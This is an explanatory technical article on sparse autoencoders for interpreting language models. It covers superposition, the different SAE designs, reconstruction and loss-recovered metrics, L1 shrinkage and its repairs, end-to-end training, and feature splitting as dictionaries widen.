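# Failure modes and evaluation of sparse autoencoder features

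## What is a sparse dictionary, and what would make one correct?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may hold thousands or millions of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept the language model uses, so that a person could tell from the active directions what the model was representing at that moment. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts people can understand, has relied heavily on the method since 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of it in language processing alone.

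### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. This vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, one of the small open models on which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained early SAEs (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023). Much SAE work uses activation vectors from the residual stream, which is the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly.

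The obvious way to read an activation is one entry at a time. In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately, the entries are called neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer learns very little from seeing such a neuron fire.

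Most SAE work starts from the picture in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). One half of that picture is the linear representation hypothesis, under which a network represents each feature (for now, some property of the input) as a direction in activation space, and represents several features at once by adding their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. Early support came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The hypothesis is less definite than its name suggests. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ on which representations count as the same, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points to work on features that do not fit in one dimension.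 An ordinary SAE assumes the simple version, with one direction per feature.

The other half is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up interference from others. The overlap can be slight in large spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a feature stored this way is useful only to the extent that its value can be recovered despite the interference.

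Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Let them point 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1. The activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which are the true strengths. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same rule keeps the right two features but at half their true strength. If all three are present equally, they cancel to (0, 0), and all three dot products are 0.

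The example also shows why recovering features always requires an assumption. The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce the same activation. We can prefer the first answer only by assuming that few features are present at once. Compressed sensing uses the same assumption to reconstruct a long vector from a short one.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 90 percent of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. In some cases between these two, some features share space and others get no direction, a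 regime that *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls partial representation. These are toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear what carries over to real networks.

### The autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of directions, finding those directions is sparse dictionary learning, a technique that dates to the 1990s. Solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable, so an SAE approximates the solution with a network that has one hidden layer. Bricken and colleagues chose this weak method partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features from the activations that the language model itself could not access.

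For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and a dictionary of $m$ directions, usually with $m$ much larger than $n$, the SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per hidden unit, and each row measures how well the activation matches a pattern. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts that measurement up or down. The activation rule $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. Each surviving value $f_i(x)$ multiplies its own decoder direction $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the sum of these, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$, is the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all the matrices and biases to minimise

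$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity term $S$ whose weight $\lambda$ sets how much error is worth accepting for a sparser code. For a given training method and dictionary size, one typically gets worse as the other improves. Nothing in this loss refers to concepts, or to what the language model goes on to do with the activation.

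Designs differ mainly in how they obtain sparsity:

- L1 training uses a ReLU, which keeps positive values and zeroes negative ones, and makes $S$ the summed size of the activations, a penalty that also pulls the surviving values down.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted to language models, keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and needs no penalty.
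- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the largest values across a whole batch, $k$ per input on average, so that some inputs can use more than others.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) brought to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that hidden unit and returns zero otherwise.

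An SAE trained with an L1 penalty can lower the penalty, and change nothing else, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match. Designers prevent this by fixing every $d_i$ at length 1, or by multiplying each activation by the length of its direction inside the penalty. JumpReLU is trained with a penalty on the number of active units. That count does not change smoothly with the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to estimate the gradient from values close to the threshold. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, BatchTopK switches after training from selecting activations across the batch to applying a single fixed threshold, so that the code for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in the batch. The number of active units can still vary widely, and Bussmann and colleagues saw one on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

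### Latents, features and the basic measurements

A latent is a hidden unit of the SAE, together with its encoder row and decoder direction. A feature is a property that the underlying language model is supposed to represent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes the same distinction, but much of the literature does not. Bricken and colleagues call the learned units features, and *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) uses "feature" for the SAE's unit and "concept" for the property. Because usage varies, "the SAE found a deception feature" could mean that the language model represents deception, or only that one of the SAE's hidden units fires on text about lying.

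"Feature" has no settled definition either. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last, though they admitted it is slightly circular. The second is easier to work with, but it excludes properties that a model has discovered and people have not, such as an unknown chemical regularity detected by a protein-folding model, which ought to count as a feature.

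The size of a dictionary is its width, the number of latents $m$. A latent is active on an input when $f_i(x) > 0$, and L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no more accurate than always predicting the average activation. To compare two latents, researchers usually take the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, $d_i \cdot d_j / (\lVert d_i\rVert \lVert d_j\rVert)$, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Any two directions in the triangle above have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

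A linear probe, unlike an SAE, starts with a concept that a person has chosen. Researchers label a set of texts, for instance as French or not French, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. A k-sparse probe may use at most $k$ of its inputs. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied such probes to neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. When the inputs are SAE latents, setting $k = 1$ tests whether a single latent is enough to predict the label. A latent that fires only on French text but misses much of it may represent something narrower, such as French nouns. The negative examples also matter, because a probe trained to tell politicians' names from random words cannot distinguish "politician" from "person", as Gurnee and colleagues note.

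### From small models to large ones

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues published results on two Pythia models. They had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict where the latent fires. By this test, SAE latents were easier to explain than neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the final one.

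Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, followed in October with a one-layer language model that had 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors. One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which that latent fires and 98 percent of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron responded as specifically to Arabic script; the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues said they chose this latent and a few others because they were easy to analyse, so the example shows that clean latents exist but not how common they are.

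In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) reported dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. One latent fired on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. In June, Gao and colleagues described a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Over the same period, researchers documented several faults: latents can split as the dictionary widens, fail to fire on some examples of their feature, mix several features, never fire, or change from one training run to the next.

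### Three standards

Calling any of these a fault assumes a standard for a correct dictionary, and at least three are in use. A dictionary might recover the features the language model itself uses, consist of latents that people can understand, or help with a task such as detecting harmful text or steering a model's output. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction, between recovering a hidden structure and claiming that the model's computation uses it. Both count as recovery here.

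Cunningham and colleagues defined recovery precisely. They assumed that every activation is a sparse sum of unknown vectors $g_j$ and sought a dictionary in which each $g_j$ has a close match. This definition allows extra latents that match no feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a stricter ideal, a "canonical" set of units that is unique and complete and whose units cannot be divided further. They conclude that SAEs do not find such a set, doubt whether one exists, and advise researchers to choose whatever width suits the task. Bricken and colleagues had stayed agnostic about whether models are in any deep sense made of features, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

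Interpretability is a weaker requirement, that a person can say when a latent fires and that the description holds on new text. Even this is hard to define exactly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, observe that the field lacks a principled definition of what it means for an SAE to learn a concept. They propose treating a concept as a set of inputs and comparing the set a human has in mind with the set on which a latent fires.

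A dictionary can meet one of these standards and fail another. A latent may track a real regularity in the text that the language model never uses, so it is interpretable but irrelevant to how the model works. A latent may be good for steering even though the explanation of why it works is wrong. A perfectly recovered feature may mean nothing to a human reader.

Recovery is the most ambitious standard, and nobody can check it directly in a language model because there is no list of the model's true features to compare with the latents. Human labels are a poor substitute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the example of the letter L, which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase. If no latent matches the label "letter L", the dictionary may have failed, or the model may have no single feature for the letter. Researchers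 can plant known features in synthetic data and test whether an SAE finds them, but the results apply to language models only as far as the synthetic data resemble real activations.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary is correct either. In the triangle example, a dictionary of four latents pointing right, left, up and down reconstructs every possible activation perfectly and never needs more than two latents at once, but only one of its directions, (1, 0), is a true feature. Sparsity favours the true dictionary here, because when the three features appear one at a time and equally often, the true dictionary uses one latent per input and the axis dictionary uses 1.67 on average. But Gao and colleagues point out that sparsity and reconstruction together can also mislead. An infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent at every point in the space, use exactly one per input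 and reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a fundamental premise of the method: optimising for reconstruction and sparsity yields directions aligned with the model's own. Cunningham and colleagues cite some support for this premise, in theoretical and experimental results where L1 training recovers the directions that generated the data. But those results start from data that are sparse sums of fixed directions, and it is uncertain whether a language model's activations have that structure.

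Researchers have no gold standard for a correct dictionary, so they use proxies. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their training runs and found none that satisfied them. A measure based on total information did not generally match their own judgement of which latents made sense, so they used inspection by eye, firing rates, reconstruction error and toy models with known answers. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss itself and called it an imperfect guide. Later work added scores for automated descriptions, probes and interventions, and gathered them into benchmark suites. The two quantities in the loss, how sparse the code is and how much of the activation it preserves, are the oldest proxies and still the easiest to compute.

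## How are sparsity and reconstruction measured, and why do L1-trained latents come out too small?

Sparsity trades off against reconstruction, so neither L0 nor reconstruction error means much on its own. Suppose one SAE has an L0 of 50 and leaves 20 percent of the variance unexplained, while another has an L0 of 100 and leaves 15 percent. The second may have a better design, or it may reconstruct better only because it uses more latents. To tell these cases apart, researchers train each design at several levels of sparsity and compare the curves of reconstruction error against L0.

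### The sparsity–fidelity frontier

For each design, researchers fix the width and the place in the language model that supplies the activations. They then train a series of SAEs that differ only in the sparsity weight $\lambda$, or in $k$ for TopK. They plot each SAE as a point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis. The points form a falling curve called the sparsity–fidelity frontier, and the design with the lower curve is considered better.

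In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues drew frontiers of this kind for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on eight billion tokens each and measured them on about two million. The activations came from three places in each of three layers: the residual stream, the attention part of the layer, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which processes each token separately. The vertical axis shows error as either the fraction of variance unexplained (one minus the explained variance) or the harm done to the model's predictions.

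Comparing SAEs by reconstruction error is fair only if they have the same width. A wider dictionary has more directions to choose from, so it reconstructs more easily at the same L0. For this reason, Gao and colleagues object to ranking SAEs of different widths by error.

L0 counts a latent that fires faintly the same as one that fires strongly. ReLU SAEs tend to have many faint activations, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and then discarding its small activations is sometimes better than training it with a strong penalty. Part of the gap between two frontiers can therefore come from faint activations that a simple cut-off would remove.

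### Spliced loss and loss recovered

Squared error weights mistakes in every direction equally, but the later layers of a language model may depend heavily on one direction and ignore another. Evaluators therefore also test the reconstruction inside the model. They first run the model on some text and record its cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Then they run it on the same text, replacing every activation at the SAE's layer with its reconstruction before the later layers run. The loss on the second run is called the spliced loss, and its increase over the first loss measures how much the reconstruction worsens the model's predictions.

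Bricken and colleagues put this rise on a scale by comparing it with a much cruder replacement. The loss recovered is

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's ordinary loss and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with zeros in place of the activations, a replacement called zero ablation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0.

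Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, published all three losses for dozens of SAEs on Gemma-7B. One of them, trained with an L1 penalty on the residual stream at layer 20, has an L0 of 16. Its clean loss is 2.54, its spliced loss 3.48 and its zero-ablation loss 19.59, so

$$1 - \frac{3.48 - 2.54}{19.59 - 2.54} = 1 - \frac{0.94}{17.05} \approx 0.945.$$

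The 0.94 rise in loss means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls, on a geometric average, by a factor of $e^{0.94}$, or about 2.6. The SAE still scores 94.5 percent because zero ablation gives a loss of 19.59, far worse than the loss of about 12.5 from guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. With uniform guessing as the zero point, the same SAE would score 90.5 percent.

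The zero-ablation loss also varies greatly from place to place, as other L1-trained SAEs from the same paper show:

| Place in Gemma-7B | L0 | Zero-ablation loss | Spliced loss | Rise over clean loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 18.1 | 16.15 | 3.18 | 0.64 | 95.3% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 14.3 | 30.36 | 3.44 | 0.90 | 96.8% |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 16.0 | 19.59 | 3.48 | 0.94 | 94.5% |
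| MLP output, layer 20 | 15.8 | 2.69 | 2.57 | 0.03 | 79.1% |
| Attention, layer 27 | 0.0 | 3.08 | 2.43 | −0.11 | 121.0% |

The SAE at layer 13 scores higher than the one at layer 6 but raises the loss more. The MLP SAE has by far the lowest score of the first four, yet it raises the loss only about a thirtieth as much as the residual stream SAE at the same layer. An MLP output is only one contribution to the residual stream, and the model predicts almost as well without it, so there is little loss to recover.

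In the last row, the SAE's latents almost never fire, so it outputs nearly the same vector for every input. Yet the model predicts better with this nearly constant output than with its own activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their text differed from Gemma's training data. They could also lower the loss at this site by mean ablation, which replaces every activation with the average one.

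The formula can also use mean ablation as its baseline instead of zeros. Always outputting the mean activation then scores zero, as it does for explained variance, so the score gives no credit for just reproducing a large constant part of the activations. This baseline would not have fixed the score at layer 27, where the mean-ablation loss is below the clean loss and the denominator is therefore negative.

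Gao and colleagues proposed measuring reconstruction quality in terms of pretraining compute instead. A language model's loss falls predictably as pretraining compute increases, so one can estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the spliced one. When they put the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4, the loss recovered was 98.2 percent, but the spliced model's loss corresponded to only 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

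That number is also easy to misread, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a modest rise in loss translates into a large cut in compute. Converting loss to compute also requires a family of models trained in the same way at different sizes, which OpenAI had and most researchers do not. The plain rise in loss is easier to report, and *Jumping Ahead* uses it as the main measure of fidelity.

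Even the raw increase in cross-entropy loss can miss changes in the model's output, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. The reconstruction could alter the probabilities of all the other tokens without changing the average loss. Many researchers therefore also compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution with and without the SAE and is zero only if the two are identical.

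### Why an L1 penalty shrinks activations

Some of the damage comes from a systematic error in the size of the activations. It appears even in the simplest possible case, where one latent is active and its decoder direction has length 1 and matches the feature exactly. Let $a$ be the feature's true strength and $z$ the latent's activation. The training loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z .$$

Setting the derivative $-2(a - z) + \lambda$ to zero gives

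$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

or $z = 0$ if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.9, 0.3 becomes 0.2, and anything up to 0.1 disappears. The SAE could have reconstructed the activation perfectly with the same single latent. It accepts an error because a smaller activation costs less, and L0 is no lower as a result.

The penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation, so weak activations lose a larger share of their value, 33 percent in the second case compared with 10 percent in the first. Statisticians know this effect from the Lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients.

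Wright and Sharkey (2024) worked out this case in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and then looked for the effect in Pythia-70M. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each layer's residual stream and compared the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. Reconstructions averaged between 84% and 89% of the original length in the first five layers and close to 100% in the last.

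However, a short reconstruction does not prove shrinkage, because even an unbiased SAE produces reconstructions shorter than the activations if it leaves part of each activation out. If the error makes up 20 percent of the average squared length, an unbiased reconstruction has about $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 89 percent, of the original length. Some of the shortfall in Pythia may come from this missing part rather than from shrinkage.

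Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated the two with a measure they call relative reconstruction bias, $\gamma$. It is the number by which one should divide all the reconstructions to make the squared error as small as possible:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]} .$$

An unbiased SAE has $\gamma = 1$, and shrinkage lowers $\gamma$ below 1. If the true strengths for the single latent above are 1 and 0.3 equally often, then $\gamma = (0.81 + 0.04)/(0.9 + 0.06)$, or about 0.89. No single correction factor can restore both strengths, because shrinkage subtracts the same constant, 0.1, from each. Dividing by $\gamma$ turns 0.9 into 1.02, which is too large, and 0.2 into 0.23, which is still too small.

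For the L1-trained SAE on Gemma-7B's residual stream at layer 20, $\gamma$ was 0.81. In a one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw shrinkage grow steadily as they raised $\lambda$. The Gemma results are less consistent, and $\gamma$ was well above 1 in several runs where most latents had died.

### Repairs

Wright and Sharkey tried to correct the sizes after training by giving each latent its own adjustable scale and training the SAE a little further without the sparsity penalty. They kept the encoder frozen because many more latents became active when it was allowed to change. Adjusting the scales alone reduced the squared error by 6 percent and closed 16 percent of the gap in perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9 and 24 percent.

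The corrections only partly matched the theory. Weak latents needed more scaling up than strong ones, as the derivation predicts. But latents that fired often also needed more scaling up, whereas the derivation predicts that frequency makes no difference, since a feature that is present twice as often doubles both the error and the penalty. The derivation covers only one latent, so it leaves out the overlap and interference between real latents.

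The Gated SAE tries to prevent this shrinkage during training. An ordinary encoder determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. The L1 penalty helps select which latents are active, but it also shrinks their activations. A Gated SAE computes selection and strength separately, using the same encoder directions but different scales and biases, and applies the penalty only to the part that determines which latents are active. Because that part's yes-or-no output provides no gradient, training adds a loss term that makes the part produce a usable reconstruction of its own.

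Training a Gated SAE takes up to 50 percent more compute per step. To account for this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the L1-trained SAEs 50 percent more latents, but the Gated SAEs still performed better at nearly every site in Gemma-7B. At layer 20 of the residual stream, a Gated SAE with an L0 of 16 had a $\gamma$ of 0.997 and a spliced loss of 2.94, against 3.48 for the L1-trained one. A Gated SAE needed 12 active latents per token to reach a spliced loss of 3.03, while an L1-trained SAE needed 28.

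Neither TopK nor JumpReLU penalises the size of activations, so their losses don't favour smaller ones. JumpReLU's threshold also removes a second cause of shrinkage, which an appendix to the Gated SAE paper illustrates with an invented example. When a feature is absent, interference from other features makes the encoder's reading vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When the feature is present, the reading is about 2. A ReLU that starts at 0 fires on half of the inputs without the feature. Raising its starting point to 1 cuts this to about 16 percent, but a ReLU outputs the distance from its starting point, so a reading of 2 produces an output of 1. JumpReLU can output 0 for readings below 1 and still output 2 for a reading of 2.

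Gao and colleagues tested whether TopK avoids shrinkage. For each input, they kept the latents the SAE had activated, froze the decoder and optimised the activation values to minimise squared error. On average, the optimised values were larger than the original ones in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, where the adjustments were also smaller.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a width of 32,768, TopK was clearly better than ReLU and about level with Gated SAEs on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. Its lead over ReLU grew with width. In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU was at least as good as TopK at every site and better than Gated. The ranking can depend on the measure, though. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK, but that its results against JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B were mixed for spliced loss.

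Shrinkage explains only a small part of these gains. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took L1-trained SAEs, froze their directions and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated frontier. In Gao and colleagues' test, the ideal activation values also closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. So the L1 penalty must also lead the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot correct.

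### Training on the model's output

All these designs are still trained to minimise squared error. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that this is the wrong goal. A pattern may account for much of the variance in the activations but have little effect on the model's predictions. An SAE trained on squared error will still use latents to represent it, and may describe the structure of the text more than the workings of the network.

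Their alternative, end-to-end training, passes the SAE's output through the rest of the frozen language model and minimises the KL divergence from the original predictions, plus an L1 penalty. The loss has no term for reconstructing the SAE's input. On the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an SAE trained this way raised the language model's loss by 0.144 with an L0 of 27.5. An ordinary SAE with almost the same rise had an L0 of 69.4. At equal L0, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss less than 45 percent as much as ordinary SAEs did, and giving the ordinary ones more latents or more data made no noticeable difference. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

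One concern about end-to-end SAEs is that they are trained on the same quantity later used to evaluate them. Braun and colleagues argue that this is the right thing to optimise because an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. But a model can reach the same predictions in more than one way. With the purely end-to-end SAE, activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, which suggests that the model was reaching its predictions by a different route. Two training runs with different random seeds also learned quite different latents.

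Braun and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which also penalises squared error in all the later layers. Its L0 was 36.8 with a loss increase of 0.125, which is still far better than ordinary training. The later activations also stayed much closer to the originals.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the benefit of full end-to-end training with far less compute. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. This cut the rise in loss by 20 to 50 percent. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of the four sparsity levels he tested, but did worse at the sparsest, 20 latents per token.

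Several other small adjustments gave similar gains, and combining them added little. One of them, a very restricted change to the SAE's weights, produced more than half of the improvement. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple, easily corrected source of error. If he is right, much of the spliced-loss gap is not evidence that ordinary SAEs learned the wrong latents.

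His other results make the spliced loss look even less decisive. Fully end-to-end SAEs had about the same loss as his fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on several tests of whether latents isolate known concepts. He suggests that end-to-end training may suffer because it cannot shuffle activations from different texts together. He also acknowledges that its latents may reflect the model's computation more faithfully and be harder to recognise with current tests.

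### What a lower curve assumes

An SAE's reconstruction error depends on its encoder as well as its dictionary, so lower error at equal L0 doesn't necessarily mean better latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated the effects of encoder and dictionary by discarding the encoders of trained SAEs and using a stronger search algorithm to choose latents from the same decoder directions. The best dictionary from a Gated SAE was then only marginally better than the best from an ordinary one. With a budget of 10 latents per input, dictionaries trained with an L0 of around 100 did better than those trained with an L0 of about 10. An SAE's position on the frontier is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its directions, even when quality means only low error.

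The large gains on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier did not bring a clear gain in interpretability. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate 342 latents without knowing which SAE design each came from, latents from Gated SAEs scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. *Jumping Ahead*, also by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, says it is unclear how well such ratings track what makes an SAE useful.

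Raising $k$ in a TopK SAE allows a closer reconstruction but can yield the wrong latents. In a synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK SAEs recovered 98.4 percent of the true features with $k = 20$ and only 23.4 percent with $k = 50$. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, minimising the reconstruction error itself leads the SAE to mix parts of several features into one latent.

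## Why do latents split as the dictionary gets wider?

Widening a dictionary makes room for new features, but it also changes latents that already seemed to work. When Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 latents on their one-layer model, one latent fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents there were three base64 latents, and with 16,384 there were many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting, in which a concept represented by one latent in a narrow dictionary is divided among several in a wider one.

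The three base64 latents together seemed to cover the cases that the single one had covered. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The researchers couldn't make sense of the third until they decoded its examples and found ordinary readable text. The digit latent raised the probability of digits much less than the letter latent did, because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is followed by something other than a digit. Here the split followed a distinction that matters for predicting the next token.

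Latents for mathematical text split in the same way. In the 512-latent dictionary, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose made generic next words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The 16,384-latent dictionary had separate latents for "the" in machine learning text, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and in abstract algebra, which made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives a simpler example, in which a "math" latent splits into "algebra" and "geometry" latents.

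### Why the loss rewards narrower latents

Splitting can lower the reconstruction error without making the code less sparse. Suppose that letters and digits in base64 produce activations of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8. A single latent pointing midway between them leaves 10 percent of the squared length of each activation unexplained. Adding one latent to the dictionary, so that each direction has its own, removes this error, and still only one latent is active at a time.

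Splitting can also make the code sparser without improving the reconstruction. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with only one active. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2 with separate latents and $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) with a single "blue square" latent. Under TopK, a combined latent leaves one of the $k$ places free for another latent. Combining latents makes the code sparser even if the network handles colour and shape entirely separately.

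Latents for a general concept and its special cases are especially unstable together. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that in an optimal L1 dictionary, no latent fires only when another is active. A "labrador" latent beside a "dog" latent violates this condition, because every labrador is a dog. The dictionary can satisfy it by replacing the "dog" latent with one latent per breed, or by keeping a "dog" latent that does not fire on labradors, which is called absorption.

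Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found none that violated the derived conditions. The derivation assumes an ideal encoder, and the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Still, if the SAE's objective rules out general and specific latents that fire together, the absence of such pairs from a dictionary is not evidence that the language model lacks a hierarchy.

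A wider dictionary can have a lower loss even when it is constructed at random. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a toy distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best possible dictionary of two latents.

### Detecting a split

Chanin and colleagues adapted k-sparse probing to test for splitting. They used the first letter of a token as their concept because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B spelling prompts and passed its activations through SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open set of SAEs. For each letter, they trained an L1-penalized linear classifier on the latents, kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained a new classifier on those alone.

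Chanin and colleagues scored each classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). If one latent covers the whole concept, adding another barely raises F1. If a latent never fires wrongly but catches only 85 percent of the true cases, its F1 is 0.92, and adding a second latent that catches the rest raises it to 1. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose after seeing that clear splits raised it by 0.05 to 0.1.

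In one SAE at the model's first layer, the score for the letter L jumped between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. In the examples, one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens starting with a capital, which explains the jump. The score for N stayed roughly flat, so the test detected no split for that letter. Splits were more common in the sparser Gemma Scope SAEs.

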